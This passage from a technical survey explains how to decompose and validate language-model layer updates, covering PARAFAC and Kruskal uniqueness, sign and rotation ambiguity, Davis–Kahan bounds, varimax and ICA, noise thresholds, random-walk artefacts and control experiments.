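X(l,t,i) ≈ Σ aᵣ(l) bᵣ(t) vᵣ(i)

The sum runs over the modes r = 1, …, R. Each term is rank-one because it is a product of single vectors. With several prompts, each term gets a fourth factor, cᵣ(p), which measures how strongly the mode occurs in prompt p. The modes come from the best fit to the updates, as in the SVD, rather than from a map between layers.

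The example with two layers shows how the extra index helps. Write X₁ for the table of updates in layer 1, with one row for each position, and X₂ for the table in layer 2. Then

X₁X₂⁻¹ = [1.25 0.75; 0.75 1.25]

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the two position profiles, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their eigenvalues, 2 and 0.5, are the ratios of each mode's strength in layer 1 to its strength in layer 2. We can then use the profiles to find the directions. Adding the two rows of X₁ gives (4, 0), which points along (1, 0), and subtracting the second row from the first gives (1.2, 1.6), which points along (0.6, 0.8). PARAFAC can recover both original directions, even though they are not perpendicular, because the relative strength of the modes changes between the layers. If both modes were twice as strong in layer 1 as in layer 2, both eigenvalues would be 2, and we could not determine the position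 profiles from the matrix.

Kruskal's condition makes this precise. The k-rank of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that any k of them are linearly independent. For three factors, an exact decomposition into R modes is unique if

k(A) + k(B) + k(V) ≥ 2R + 2

With three modes and a k-rank of 3 for each factor, the k-ranks sum to 9, which satisfies Kruskal's condition because the required minimum is 8. If two of the three layer profiles are proportional, k(A) falls to 1 and the sum to 7. Those two modes can then mix, as two directions with equal singular values can in an ordinary SVD. For R modes and N factors, the k-ranks must sum to at least 2R + N − 1. This condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. With 32 layers, 50 positions and the highest possible k-ranks, it guarantees uniqueness for up to 80 modes.

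The decomposition is unique only up to the order and scale of its modes. Doubling a layer profile and halving the direction, or reversing the signs of both, leaves their product unchanged. More seriously, the guarantee applies to an exact decomposition, and real updates will contain much that a few modes cannot reproduce. If most modes grow stronger with depth, which is plausible because updates in Llama 3.1 8B get longer with depth, their layer profiles may be nearly proportional. A little noise could then change the result considerably.

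This decomposition is also harder to fit than the SVD. Finding the smallest R that reproduces an array exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so researchers choose R by trial. Tarasov and colleagues add that when R is 2 or more, a best approximation may not exist. In that case, the fit can keep improving while two modes grow without limit and almost cancel each other. Requiring non-negative or sparse factors can make the fit more stable, but it also partly determines the modes. At a minimum, it is sensible to run the fit from several random starting points and compare the results.

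PARAFAC is very restrictive. For 100 prompts and ten modes, an SVD of the flattened matrix gives 1.6 million scores. PARAFAC replaces them with 182 numbers per mode (one for each prompt, one for each layer and one for each position), or 1,820 in total. It can therefore never explain more of the same array than an SVD with the same number of modes.

PARAFAC requires each mode to be a single layer profile multiplied by a single position profile, and this restriction is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model writes a fact along one direction at a person's name in an early layer, and attention copies it to the last token in a later layer. The strengths, with layers as rows and positions as columns, are [1 0; 0 1]. No single product of profiles gives this table, so PARAFAC needs two modes with the same direction. The k-rank of the directions is then 1, Kruskal's sum is 5 instead of the required 6, and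 the layer and position profiles are no longer unique. An ordinary SVD would find the one direction, and a table of its scores by layer and position would show the move. Attention mainly moves information between tokens, so this is a significant weakness of PARAFAC.

Few published studies apply these methods to language-model activations. Tarasov and colleagues call interpretability the least developed use of these methods after tokenization. Of the three substantive works they discuss, one analyses the weights of a simplified MLP, another extends sparse autoencoders, and the third represents the whole transformer as a single four-way array. None of them factorises activations by layer and position. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) comes closer by applying PARAFAC to arrays of position, coordinate and prompt, but it treats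 each layer separately. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) extends the approach to more models, again without layer as a factor. Both papers decompose activations rather than layer updates, so how well PARAFAC describes the updates remains an open question.

### When positions correspond

Using a position profile means assuming that each position plays the same role in every prompt, which is true only if the prompts share a template. In "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is", the fourth word is always the country. But in "The capital of Burkina Faso is", the longer name moves "is" from fifth place to sixth. Counting from the end aligns "is" again, but a two-word name still can't be matched word for word with a one-word name. The same problem arises when the model splits words into different numbers of tokens.

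In ordinary text, position 7 may hold a verb in one passage and a comma in another. Averages over thousands of passages can still reveal a general effect of position, because the particular words largely cancel out. Song and Zhong found similar position averages even when they gave BLOOM random tokens. PARAFAC makes a stronger assumption, since it multiplies one position profile by a single strength for each prompt.

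For ordinary text it therefore seems better to merge prompts and positions but keep the layers separate:

X(n,l,i) ≈ Σ sᵣ(n) aᵣ(l) vᵣ(i)

Here n indexes every token in every prompt. Layer 5 is the same layer for all of them, so the layer profiles remain meaningful. Each token has its own strength sᵣ(n) on mode r, and we can look up which words have the largest values. Kruskal's condition applies here too. This still assumes that each mode has the same layer profile for every token, which can fail if a word takes more layers to process in one sentence than in another.

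### Differences between neighbouring tokens

One could also treat a text as a path and study the steps from one token to the next, h(l,t+1) − h(l,t). In Song and Zhong's notation, such a step is

pos(t+1) − pos(t) + resid(c,t+1) − resid(c,t)

Subtracting the vectors at neighboring positions cancels the overall average and the context term. The position averages change smoothly, so their difference is usually small. The rest is mostly the difference between the two residuals, which contain token-specific information. The step from "river" to "bank" therefore mainly reflects the change of word, and no layer has turned one vector into the other.

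The components of these steps may therefore describe states. Suppose neighbouring vectors share only the passage's topic, with covariance T, and the rest varies independently from token to token, with covariance W. The states then have covariance T + W, and the steps have covariance 2W, so PCA on the steps gives the same directions as PCA on the states after subtracting each passage's average. This is only an approximation, because real neighbours share more than a topic. Position can also matter more than this assumes. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only on addition, the position averages jumped instead of changing smoothly.

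Some researchers have applied DMD to such sequences, fitting a linear map from each item to the next. Kayal and Dashti mention a 2019 paper that used a version of DMD across the words of a sentence. *Representations Matter* (Akrout, 2023) applied DMD across the sentences of 238 Wikipedia biographies and of GPT-3's versions of them. The GPT-3 texts had fewer lasting modes, and Akrout linked invented content to cases where the Wikipedia text had many more than the GPT-3 version. However, the vectors came from a separate sentence encoder with 384 dimensions, not from GPT-3's residual stream. The length of a paragraph can also affect the count, because nine sentences yield only eight consecutive pairs and therefore at most eight modes with non-zero eigenvalues.

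*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) continues this line of work with token embeddings of answers. It adds non-linear functions of the embeddings, fits one map to accurate answers and another to hallucinated ones, and passes each new answer through both. These modes describe how a finished text proceeds from token to token.

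## Why are a component's sign and rotation arbitrary, and how are they fixed?

An SVD returns each mode as a direction v and a column of scores s, one for each update. The mode contributes the product s vᵀ to the centred update matrix, and reversing both factors leaves this product unchanged:

(−s)(−v)ᵀ = s vᵀ

A score of 3 on the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a score of −3 on (−0.8, −0.6) both represent a movement of (2.4, 1.8). The explained variance and the magnitudes of the scores are also the same. "This token moved in the positive direction" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses which direction is positive. The choice matters when averaging scores over several runs, because opposite signs would cancel, and when adding the direction to a model's activations, because the wrong sign pushes the model the opposite way.

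Unless the researcher fixes a component's sign, it depends on the software. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four pairs of singular vectors. They explain that the sign is a by-product of steps that keep the calculation numerically stable. One of the routines also has a random element, so its results may change from run to run.

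A component can therefore have large negative scores on the text it responds to. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) found a component of GPT-2 Small's residual-stream states that scored −22.4 at the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". When they replaced "after" with "when", the score at that position was only −1.0.

### Choosing a sign

The simplest conventions use only the coordinates of the direction. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) lists the defaults of three statistics packages. MATLAB makes the coordinate with the largest absolute value positive, Stata makes the sum of the coordinates positive, and R makes the first coordinate non-negative. MATLAB would keep the direction (−0.6, 0.7, −0.4), while Stata and R would reverse it.

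The MATLAB rule can fail when the two largest coordinates are almost equal in magnitude. The directions (0.71, −0.70) and (0.70, −0.71) nearly coincide, but the rule turns the second into (−0.70, 0.71), which points almost the opposite way from the first. This is a risk in a space of 4,096 coordinates, where often no single coordinate stands out. If one does, perhaps because of massive activations, the sign is stable but depends on a coordinate that may have little to do with the rest of the mode.

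Bro and colleagues argue that a direction should point the same way as most of the data it represents. For an update matrix with rows xᵢ, their rule computes

S = Σ sign(vᵀxᵢ) (vᵀxᵢ)²

and reverses v if S is negative. They tested the rule on 61 fluorescence spectra, which they resampled a hundred times. The leading directions kept changing sign between samples until they applied the rule, after which the signs agreed.

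Those spectra share a common positive shape, so it is clear which way most of them point. Centred updates have no such majority direction, because their scores always add up to zero. If the scores are 6, −2, −2 and −2, then S = 36 − 12 = 24, and the rule makes the one long movement positive instead of the three short ones. If they are 10, 10, −10 and −10, then S is zero and the sign is arbitrary again. Bro and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their algorithm partly compensates by computing a similar sum over the columns of the matrix and, if the two sums disagree, using the sign of the one with the larger absolute value. For updates, however, the column sum depends only on the coordinates of v, so the sign may again depend on the choice of axes. They corrected this last step in an *Erratum* (2008), so any code based on the original figure is worth checking.

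One can also choose the sign that agrees with a reference run. *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021) describes a version for brain recordings, which averages a component over all subjects and flips its sign in each subject where it correlates negatively with the average. This method depends on most signs already agreeing. If half the runs return v and the other half −v, the average is zero and can't be used to choose a sign. Using a single run as the reference avoids this problem, but the sign is still unreliable if the new direction is nearly perpendicular to the reference.

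*Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) looks for the signs that maximize the sum of all pairwise cosine similarities, without using a reference. Even the best choice can leave some pairs with negative similarity. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise cosines of −0.5. Reversing any one of them makes two of the cosines positive but leaves the third negative.

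A behavioural anchor defines "positive" by a direction's effect on the model's output, which none of these rules does. For example, a direction could be called positive if it raises the logit of "yes", the number from which the model computes that word's probability. The simplest test is to take the dot product of v with the output matrix's column for "yes" and check its sign. But if v raises "yes" by 0.3 and "no" by 0.5, "yes" becomes less likely relative to "no", so the difference between the two logits is a better anchor than a single logit. The dot product also leaves out the final normalisation and how later layers respond to the direction. Adding v to the residual stream and measuring the output would include both. If the mode has almost nothing to do with "yes" or "no", perhaps because it concerns commas, its sign is still arbitrary and its name is now misleading.

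Labelled examples can also fix the sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software library for steering language models, computes the average projection of positive and of negative examples onto a direction and reverses the direction if the positive average is lower. This works as long as the two averages differ clearly. Liu and Han avoid choosing a sign by letting a component's two sides have separate labels, since quite different text may score highly on each.

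### When eigenvalues are nearly equal

If all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix C differ, the sign is the only thing left to choose. If two directions v₁ and v₂ have the same eigenvalue λ, there is much more freedom, because

C(a v₁ + b v₂) = aλv₁ + bλv₂ = λ(a v₁ + b v₂)

If two components have equal eigenvalues, every nonzero linear combination of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. Any perpendicular pair in their plane explains the same variance, so the software returns one of infinitely many equivalent pairs.

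*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal set of prompt pairs whose contrast differences are all identical. Centring these differences leaves only zeros, so all eigenvalues are equal and the first component is undefined.

Exact equality is rare in measured data, but near equality causes much the same trouble. Suppose the true covariance matrix has eigenvalues a and b along the two axes, and the estimate contains an off-diagonal error e:

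[a e; e b]

To find the new eigenvectors, we rotate the axes by an angle θ until the off-diagonal entry disappears. After the rotation, that entry is e cos 2θ − ½(a − b) sin 2θ. Setting it to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2e / (a − b)

With eigenvalues of 10 and 9.8 and an error of 0.1, tan 2θ = 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the directions turn by 22.5 degrees. If the second eigenvalue is 2 instead, tan 2θ = 0.2/8 = 0.025, and they turn by only 0.7 degrees.

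For normally distributed data with variances of 10 and 9.8, the typical off-diagonal error from n independent updates is √(10 × 9.8 / n). An error of 0.1 is therefore not unusual, even with about 9,800 updates. Reducing the turn to one degree would take about eight million updates, and more if many of the tokens come from the same passage.

In the example with the large turn, the eigenvalues move only from 10 and 9.8 to about 10.04 and 9.76, so a stable spectrum is no evidence of stable directions. Wang and colleagues found very steady singular values across samples of 10 million tokens, but this doesn't show whether the directions were steady too. Their figures for MLP outputs suggest that neighbouring singular values are often close. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, all 4,096 singular values lay within a factor of 100 of each other, so one exceeds the next by only about 0.1 per cent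 on average, though the leading few may be much further apart.

### The Davis–Kahan bound

The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this calculation to matrices of any size. It limits the angle between a true eigenvector and its estimate to roughly the size of the error divided by the spectral gap. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give this form for the j-th direction:

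sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

Here Ĉ is the estimated covariance matrix, and ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the greatest length to which the error matrix can stretch a unit vector. The denominator is the gap to the nearer neighbouring eigenvalue, or to the one below for the leading direction. The original theorem has no factor of 2, but it uses the gap between true and estimated eigenvalues, which makes it harder to use in proofs.

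| True eigenvalues, with an error of 0.1 | Actual turn | Limit from the original theorem | Limit from the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9.8 | 22.5° | 24.5° | none (90°) |
| 10 and 2 | 0.7° | 0.7° | 1.4° |

Both versions describe the worst case, so a high limit doesn't prove that a direction has moved. The error may lie elsewhere in the matrix. But Yu and colleagues give an example in which the true eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and an error slightly larger than 1 replaces the leading direction with a perpendicular one.

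If we have estimates from two halves of the text, we can measure the angle between them directly, without the bound. The bound is more useful for explaining why only some modes reproduce, or for judging in advance how accurate the covariance has to be.

An eigenvalue of a covariance matrix can never move by more than ‖Ĉ − C‖, however small the gap between it and its neighbours. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) proved a similar guarantee for the eigenvalues of a linear map fitted between layers. The first version included the spectral gap, which only the directions require. Removing it reduced the data needed for the guarantee on GPT-2 Small by nine orders of magnitude.

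### Comparing subspaces instead of directions

In the example with eigenvalues of 10 and 9.8, both directions turn but the plane they span stays the same. The plane is at risk only if there is also an error involving a third direction, and then the gap between the second and third eigenvalues matters. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states the bound for the subspace of the first k components:

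sin Θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

Θ is the largest principal angle between the true and estimated subspaces. If the eigenvalues are 10, 9.8 and 2 and the error has size 0.1, the bound does not limit the angle when we keep one component, but limits it to about 1.5 degrees when we keep two. So it makes sense to cut the list of components at a large gap and compare the subspaces as wholes.

To calculate the principal angles, write the k directions from each analysis as the columns of V and W. The singular values σᵢ of the small matrix VᵀW are the cosines of the angles:

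cos θᵢ = σᵢ

The projection overlap summarises them in one number, which ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones:

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

For example, let V consist of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and W of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.64, 0.48, 0.6). Then

VᵀW = [0.6 −0.64; 0.8 0.48]

Its singular values are 1 and 0.8, so the principal angles are 0 and 36.9 degrees, and the overlap is (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. Matching the directions in order would give cosines of only 0.6 and 0.48, even though the two planes share one direction and are not far apart in the other.

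Because the overlap is an average, it can hide differences between the angles, so it is safer to report the angles themselves. For example, two planes have an overlap of 0.5 if they share one direction and are perpendicular in the other, but also if both angles are 45 degrees. The overlap also rises with the subspace dimension k, even when the subspaces are unrelated. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random 50-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 50/4,096, or about 0.01, while two random 2,048-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 0.5.

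Kayal and Dashti used principal angles to compare the modes of the maps they fitted to different topics. They took 50 modes for each of 57 exam subjects and combined the angles into a distance, √(Σθᵢ²), that doesn't depend on the order or scale of the modes. When they computed subspaces from separate halves of each subject's prompts, a half was closest to the other half from the same subject about 97 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the subspaces carry information about the subject. The angles between matching halves may still be large, because each half only has to be closer to its partner than to the other subjects.

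Removing a whole subspace from a model's activations also has the same effect whichever axes one chooses within it. This may be why Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found similarly small effects for the PCA and independent component analysis versions of their sycophancy subspaces.

*Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) shows that the Davis–Kahan bound also limits how far apart two sets of directions remain after the best rotation of one onto the other. This rotation makes the two sets comparable, but it doesn't identify which axes within the subspace are worth interpreting.

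### Stable components can still be mixtures

A large spectral gap makes a component reproducible, but a reproducible component may still mix two features of the model. Suppose a layer moves French text along f₁ = (1, 0) and legal text along f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. Let the strengths of the two movements vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix is then

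f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ = [1.25 0.43; 0.43 0.75]

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The leading component points halfway between the features, 30 degrees from each, and explains 75 per cent of the variance. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies 60 degrees from both features. Scores on the first component are high for both French and legal text, while scores on the second separate French text from legal text. Neither component corresponds to one of the original features. More data would not recover those features, because the gap between the eigenvalues is wide and the components are already estimated accurately.

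If one feature is stronger, PCA matches it more closely than the other. With a variance of 4 for French (f₁) and 1 for legal text (f₂), the leading component is 7 degrees from f₁ and the second is 37 degrees from f₂. Two perpendicular directions cannot both match features that are 60 degrees apart, so the two errors add up to at least 30 degrees.

### Criteria that choose axes

To find the original features, we need a criterion other than variance. Write the retained part of the update matrix as S Vᵀ, where S holds the scores. For any rotation R,

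S Vᵀ = (S R)(V R)ᵀ

so rotating scores and directions together doesn't change how well they reproduce the updates. PCA chooses the rotation that puts as much variance as possible into the leading components. Other methods look for scores that are large for a few tokens and close to zero for the rest.

Varimax, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, maximises the fourth powers of the scores. It usually starts from scores that have been rescaled to the same variance. If U holds these rescaled scores for n updates, varimax looks for the rotation R that maximises

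Σ (1/n) Σ (UR)ᵢⱼ⁴

where the sums run over the components j and the updates i. (The full formula subtracts a term that is constant in this case.) Two tokens with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give fourth powers that add up to 2. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes every score 0.71 or −0.71, and the fourth powers then add up to only 1. Varimax therefore prefers the original axes, in which each token has a score on only one mode.

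Statisticians long doubted that such a rotation could recover anything real. If the underlying factors are independent and normal with equal variances, all rotations fit equally well, because rotating the factors doesn't change their joint distribution. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, point out that no other distribution of independent variables has this symmetry. They prove that varimax can recover the factors, up to their order and signs, if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A factor that is exactly zero for more than five sixths of the observations always has heavy enough tails. A mode that concerns only a few kinds of token might well come close to being this sparse. The proof also assumes that the observations are independent, which tokens from the same passage are not.

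One can check the condition by plotting the scores of pairs of principal components. Rohe and Zeng did this with data from 300,000 *New York Times* articles and saw streaks running out from the centre at an angle to the axes. Varimax aligned the streaks with the axes. If the points fill a disc evenly, no rotation is more convincing than another. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines harder cases, in which the tails become less heavy or the number of factors grows, and derives conditions under which varimax works or fails.

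Independent component analysis (ICA) first "whitens" the data by rescaling the principal components so that each has a variance of 1. All eigenvalues are then equal, so the covariance no longer favours any set of axes. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the scores as far from normally distributed as possible. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) describes a basic version, which assumes that the components are independent and non-normal and that there are as many components as measured variables. This version leaves the components' order, sign and scale undetermined.

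Whitening also lets us recover features that are not perpendicular. In the example with French and legal text, it moves the two features apart until they are at right angles, so a rotation can line up with both. Undoing the whitening then restores the 60-degree angle between them. This works only if we rotate the whitened scores, because the original directions would stay perpendicular when rotated and couldn't match both features.

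Sparse autoencoders instead assume that each activation combines a few directions from a dictionary that may contain many more directions than the space has dimensions. PARAFAC uses information about how each mode's strength varies across layers and positions.

| Method | Main assumptions | What stays arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular directions, distinct eigenvalues | sign |
| Varimax on rescaled scores | independent factors with heavy tails | order, sign |
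| ICA | independent, non-normal components, no more of them than dimensions | order, sign, scale |
| Sparse autoencoder | few active directions in each activation | order, sign and scale at best |

"At best" in the last row is Dhor and Chen's assessment. They note that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds find materially different features in the same activations, and that no theorem guarantees they will find the same ones. ICA results can also vary between runs, because the search may stop at a local optimum. Hyvärinen recommends running ICA from many starting points and matching the components across runs, since a component that recurs is less likely to be an accident of the search.

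The search may also fail to settle on any solution. When Liu and Han applied ICA to the states of three small language models, unusually long vectors and a few slow or oscillating components often kept the calculation from converging. With a million token positions from GPT-2 Small, the standard method converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every state to unit length raised this to 8, and accepting layers in which 95 per cent of the components had settled raised it to 10. They then examined 150 randomly chosen components from the three models and found a usable label for 142. In a test of predicting a given concept from a few components, ICA did consistently better than PCA. This result is more informative here than the labelling result because it compares two choices of axes for the same kind of data.

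The components that deviated most from a normal distribution also tended to depend on the fewest preceding words. Heavy tails often come from a particular word or short phrase, and such patterns are easy to label. If the same is true of layer updates, varimax and ICA would tend to find changes that a layer makes to a few kinds of token, and could miss a gradual shift that affects nearly all tokens.

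## Which components could come from noise or from the method itself?

PCA returns as many components as the data has dimensions, whether or not the data contains a pattern. A table of random numbers with 4,096 columns yields 4,096 components, and the first explains more variance than the second only because PCA sorts them by variance. To judge a component of layer updates, we therefore need to compare its variance with that of the same-ranked component in a baseline. The baseline can be random numbers, a random walk, or an untrained network.

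### How many components to keep

Suppose every update consists of d independent random numbers with a variance of 1. No direction is special, and with unlimited data every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would be 1. With n updates, some directions happen to show more spread than others. When n and d are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues between

(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²

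For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096. With 16,384 updates, the eigenvalues of pure noise run from 0.25 to 2.25, so the largest is nine times the smallest. With 409,600 updates, they run from 0.81 to 1.21. The usual rule is to multiply the upper edge by the variance of the noise and keep the components whose eigenvalues exceed the result.

This rule can miss real modes. With 16,384 updates, a true direction needs a variance above 1.5 to produce an eigenvalue beyond the edge. A direction with a variance of 2 passes, with an eigenvalue of about 2.5, but the estimated direction is still about 39 degrees from the true one.

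With a lot of text, the rule has the opposite problem. In samples of 10 million tokens, like those of Wang and colleagues, noise of this kind would put every eigenvalue within about 4 per cent of the average. The eigenvalues of the attention outputs they measured varied far more than this, so a great many components would pass. We can then use the edge to identify components that exceed sampling noise, but it hardly helps us decide how many are worth keeping.

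Parallel analysis replaces the formula with a simulation. It shuffles each column of the update matrix separately, which keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the relationships between coordinates. After many shuffles, it keeps each component whose eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the eigenvalues of the same rank from the shuffled data. SOCR, a statistics teaching project at the University of Michigan, lists this method in its course notes alongside cross-validated reconstruction.

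For the residual stream, the result of the shuffling test depends on the choice of axes. The first worked example had XᵀX = [10 8; 8 10], with eigenvalues of 18 and 2. In a large sample with this covariance pattern, shuffling the columns removes the 8s and leaves both eigenvalues near 10, so the leading component passes easily. If we first rotate the axes to align with the two components, the matrix becomes [18 0; 0 2]. Shuffling then leaves the eigenvalues near 18 and 2, so the same component fails. Rotating the coordinates at random before the test avoids this dependence because it spreads the variance almost evenly over the columns.

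Cross-validated reconstruction tests how well the modes predict data that weren't used to find them. One hides some coordinates of each new update, estimates the scores from the visible coordinates and predicts the hidden ones. If the only mode is (0.8, 0.6) and the visible first coordinate is 8, the estimated score is 10 and the predicted second coordinate is 6. Hiding coordinates is necessary because projecting a whole update onto the modes computes the scores from the same coordinates being reconstructed, so adding even a random direction never increases the error. With hidden coordinates, the error typically falls at first as one adds modes and rises again once the extra modes mostly fit noise, so one keeps the number of modes that gives the lowest error.

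### Tokens from the same document

All three methods give wrong results if they ignore the similarity between tokens from the same document. If, in an extreme case, all the tokens in each run of 25 had the same update, the 409,600 updates would contain only 16,384 different ones, and noise could produce eigenvalues up to 2.25. The formula with n = 409,600 would put the edge at 1.21 and count many noise components as real.

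Ordinary parallel analysis fails for the same reason, since shuffling single entries destroys the resemblance between neighbouring tokens and makes the threshold too low. One can instead cut the documents to equal length and shuffle whole documents separately for each coordinate, keeping the tokens within each document in order. This also preserves the effects of token position, so one should subtract the average at each position before shuffling.

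A direction specific to one document can pass cross-validation. If updates from a long article on chess are used both to find the directions and to test them, a "chess" direction will predict the hidden coordinates well. The hidden coordinates should therefore come from documents that were not used to find the directions.

A bootstrap shows how much the results vary with the choice of text. Each of perhaps a few hundred rounds draws documents at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, then repeats the decomposition. Drawing single tokens would make the results look too stable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, notes that bootstrapping can reuse stored activations, so the model only has to run once. To save storage, one can divide the documents into 20 groups, keep only the running totals for each, and resample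 the groups. The totals take about 2.7 GB per layer in 64-bit precision, but 20 groups give only a rough range.

PCA can still validly describe the data when the rows are dependent. *Factor-Based Framework for Multivariate and Multi-step-ahead Forecasting of Large Scale Time Series* notes that PCA remains useful for measurements over time as long as one doesn't use it for statistical inference. For example, one can report that a direction explains 12 per cent of the variance in these texts without assuming that the rows are independent, but claiming that it would explain about 12 per cent in other texts requires either that assumption or a method that allows for the dependence.

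### Why wandering paths look smooth

States along depth raise a different problem, because each state contains all the earlier updates. Suppose a token starts at (0, 0) and takes two steps of length 1 at right angles, so that its states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). PCA on the three centred states gives a leading direction of (1, 1)/√2, which explains 75 per cent of the variance. The scores on this direction rise steadily, from −0.71 to 0 to 0.71. The scores on the second direction form a single bump, at −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24. The result looks like a main trend with a bend, although the two steps share no direction.

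Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked this out for long random walks, in which every step is independent of the others. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two states is roughly the number of steps they share. After centring, the scores on component k approach a cosine curve, cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n the number of steps. The share of variance is

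6 / (π²k²)

which gives about 61 per cent for the first component, 15 for the second and 7 for the third. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. The result hardly changes for the 33 states of one token in a 32-layer model. With perpendicular steps of equal length, the first component still holds 61 per cent.

A random walk would also produce a smooth curve, with two components explaining about three quarters of the variance in a token's path. The smooth curves ordered by depth in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* therefore need a comparison with random walks before we can conclude much from their shape. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as they would without it. A process that passes through distinct stages can produce similar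 cosine-like curves, so finding one doesn't prove that the path is random.

The same artefact has misled researchers in other fields. In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn showed in a 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations" that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are smooth, or that have the same shape but start at different times. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss his paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. In economics, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, warn that analysing the covariance of many slowly changing series can produce spurious relationships. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, calls a random walk the "null hypothesis" for ordered data with memory. For states across layers, a random walk is a better comparison than independent noise.

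Updates are less prone to this artefact because they are the individual steps rather than the running total. In the small example, the two updates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SVD without centring gives each direction half of the squared length, so neither component leads. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein likewise find that the spectrum for independent samples is flat on average, apart from the slope that comes from sorting the eigenvalues.

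The artefact returns in a weaker form if updates change gradually with depth. Suppose adjacent updates in a 32-layer model have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each additional layer of separation. The first component of one token's updates would then account for about 25 per cent of the variance, versus about 3 per cent for independent updates. Its scores would again change smoothly with depth, even though no layer has a special role.

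If each token in a large pool moved in its own random directions, those directions would average out, and the pooled states would have no dominant component. Only the movement that tokens share would remain, which is the path of the layer averages. The random-walk problem is therefore most serious for single tokens, averages over tokens, and pooled states that still include each layer's mean.

### Four controls

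Each of the following controls changes one thing and preserves the rest.

| Control | What it preserves | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | architecture, text and analysis | that the architecture and the text alone produce the component |
| Updates in shuffled layer order | every update and the total movement | that a smooth path would arise in any order |
| Gaussian data with matched covariance | mean and covariance | that a cluster or heavy tail follows from the covariance alone |
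| Split halves by document | model and analysis | that the component depends on a few documents |

An untrained model can be an unfair comparison if its random weights are too small or too large. One can use the model's actual starting weights or draw new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing all other weights tests whether a component was already present in the embeddings.

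Shuffling the layer order tests only patterns over depth, because it can't change the components of a pooled update matrix. The shuffled control adds a token's updates to its embedding in a random order, which gives an artificial path with the same start and end as the real one. If the artificial paths also have a smooth curve and a first component with 60 per cent of the variance, those features are weak evidence about the order in which the layers work. A test of an average path uses the same random order for every token.

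Gaussian data with the same covariance as the original has the same principal components and explained variance, apart from sampling error, so it can't test either of those. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single Gaussian cloud, a set of clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all of which have the same principal components. Gaussian data can test further findings, such as streaks in a plot of two scores or sparse axes found by varimax. If varimax finds equally sparse axes in the Gaussian data, the result contains no information beyond the covariance. The artificial data should also include a part shared by all tokens of a document, so that its tokens have the same dependence as those in the real data.

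The split-half test runs as follows:

1. Put copies and near-copies of a document into one group, then assign the groups at random to two halves.
2. Centre and decompose each half separately, with the same settings.
3. Compute the principal angles between the first k directions of the two halves.
4. Repeat this with new random splits, and compare the overlap with the k/d expected for unrelated subspaces.

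The grouping matters because web text contains many repeated passages, such as licence notices, and if the same notice lands in both halves, its direction will reproduce. When two eigenvalues are close, the individual directions may differ between halves even though the plane they span matches, as the Davis–Kahan bound predicts. Artefacts of the architecture or of PCA itself will also appear in both halves, so this test can't replace the other controls.

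### Tests on randomly initialised transformers

Researchers have recently run several interpretability methods on networks with random weights. The results of the studies below suggest which claims about modes need to be checked against an untrained network, although none of these studies decomposes layer updates.

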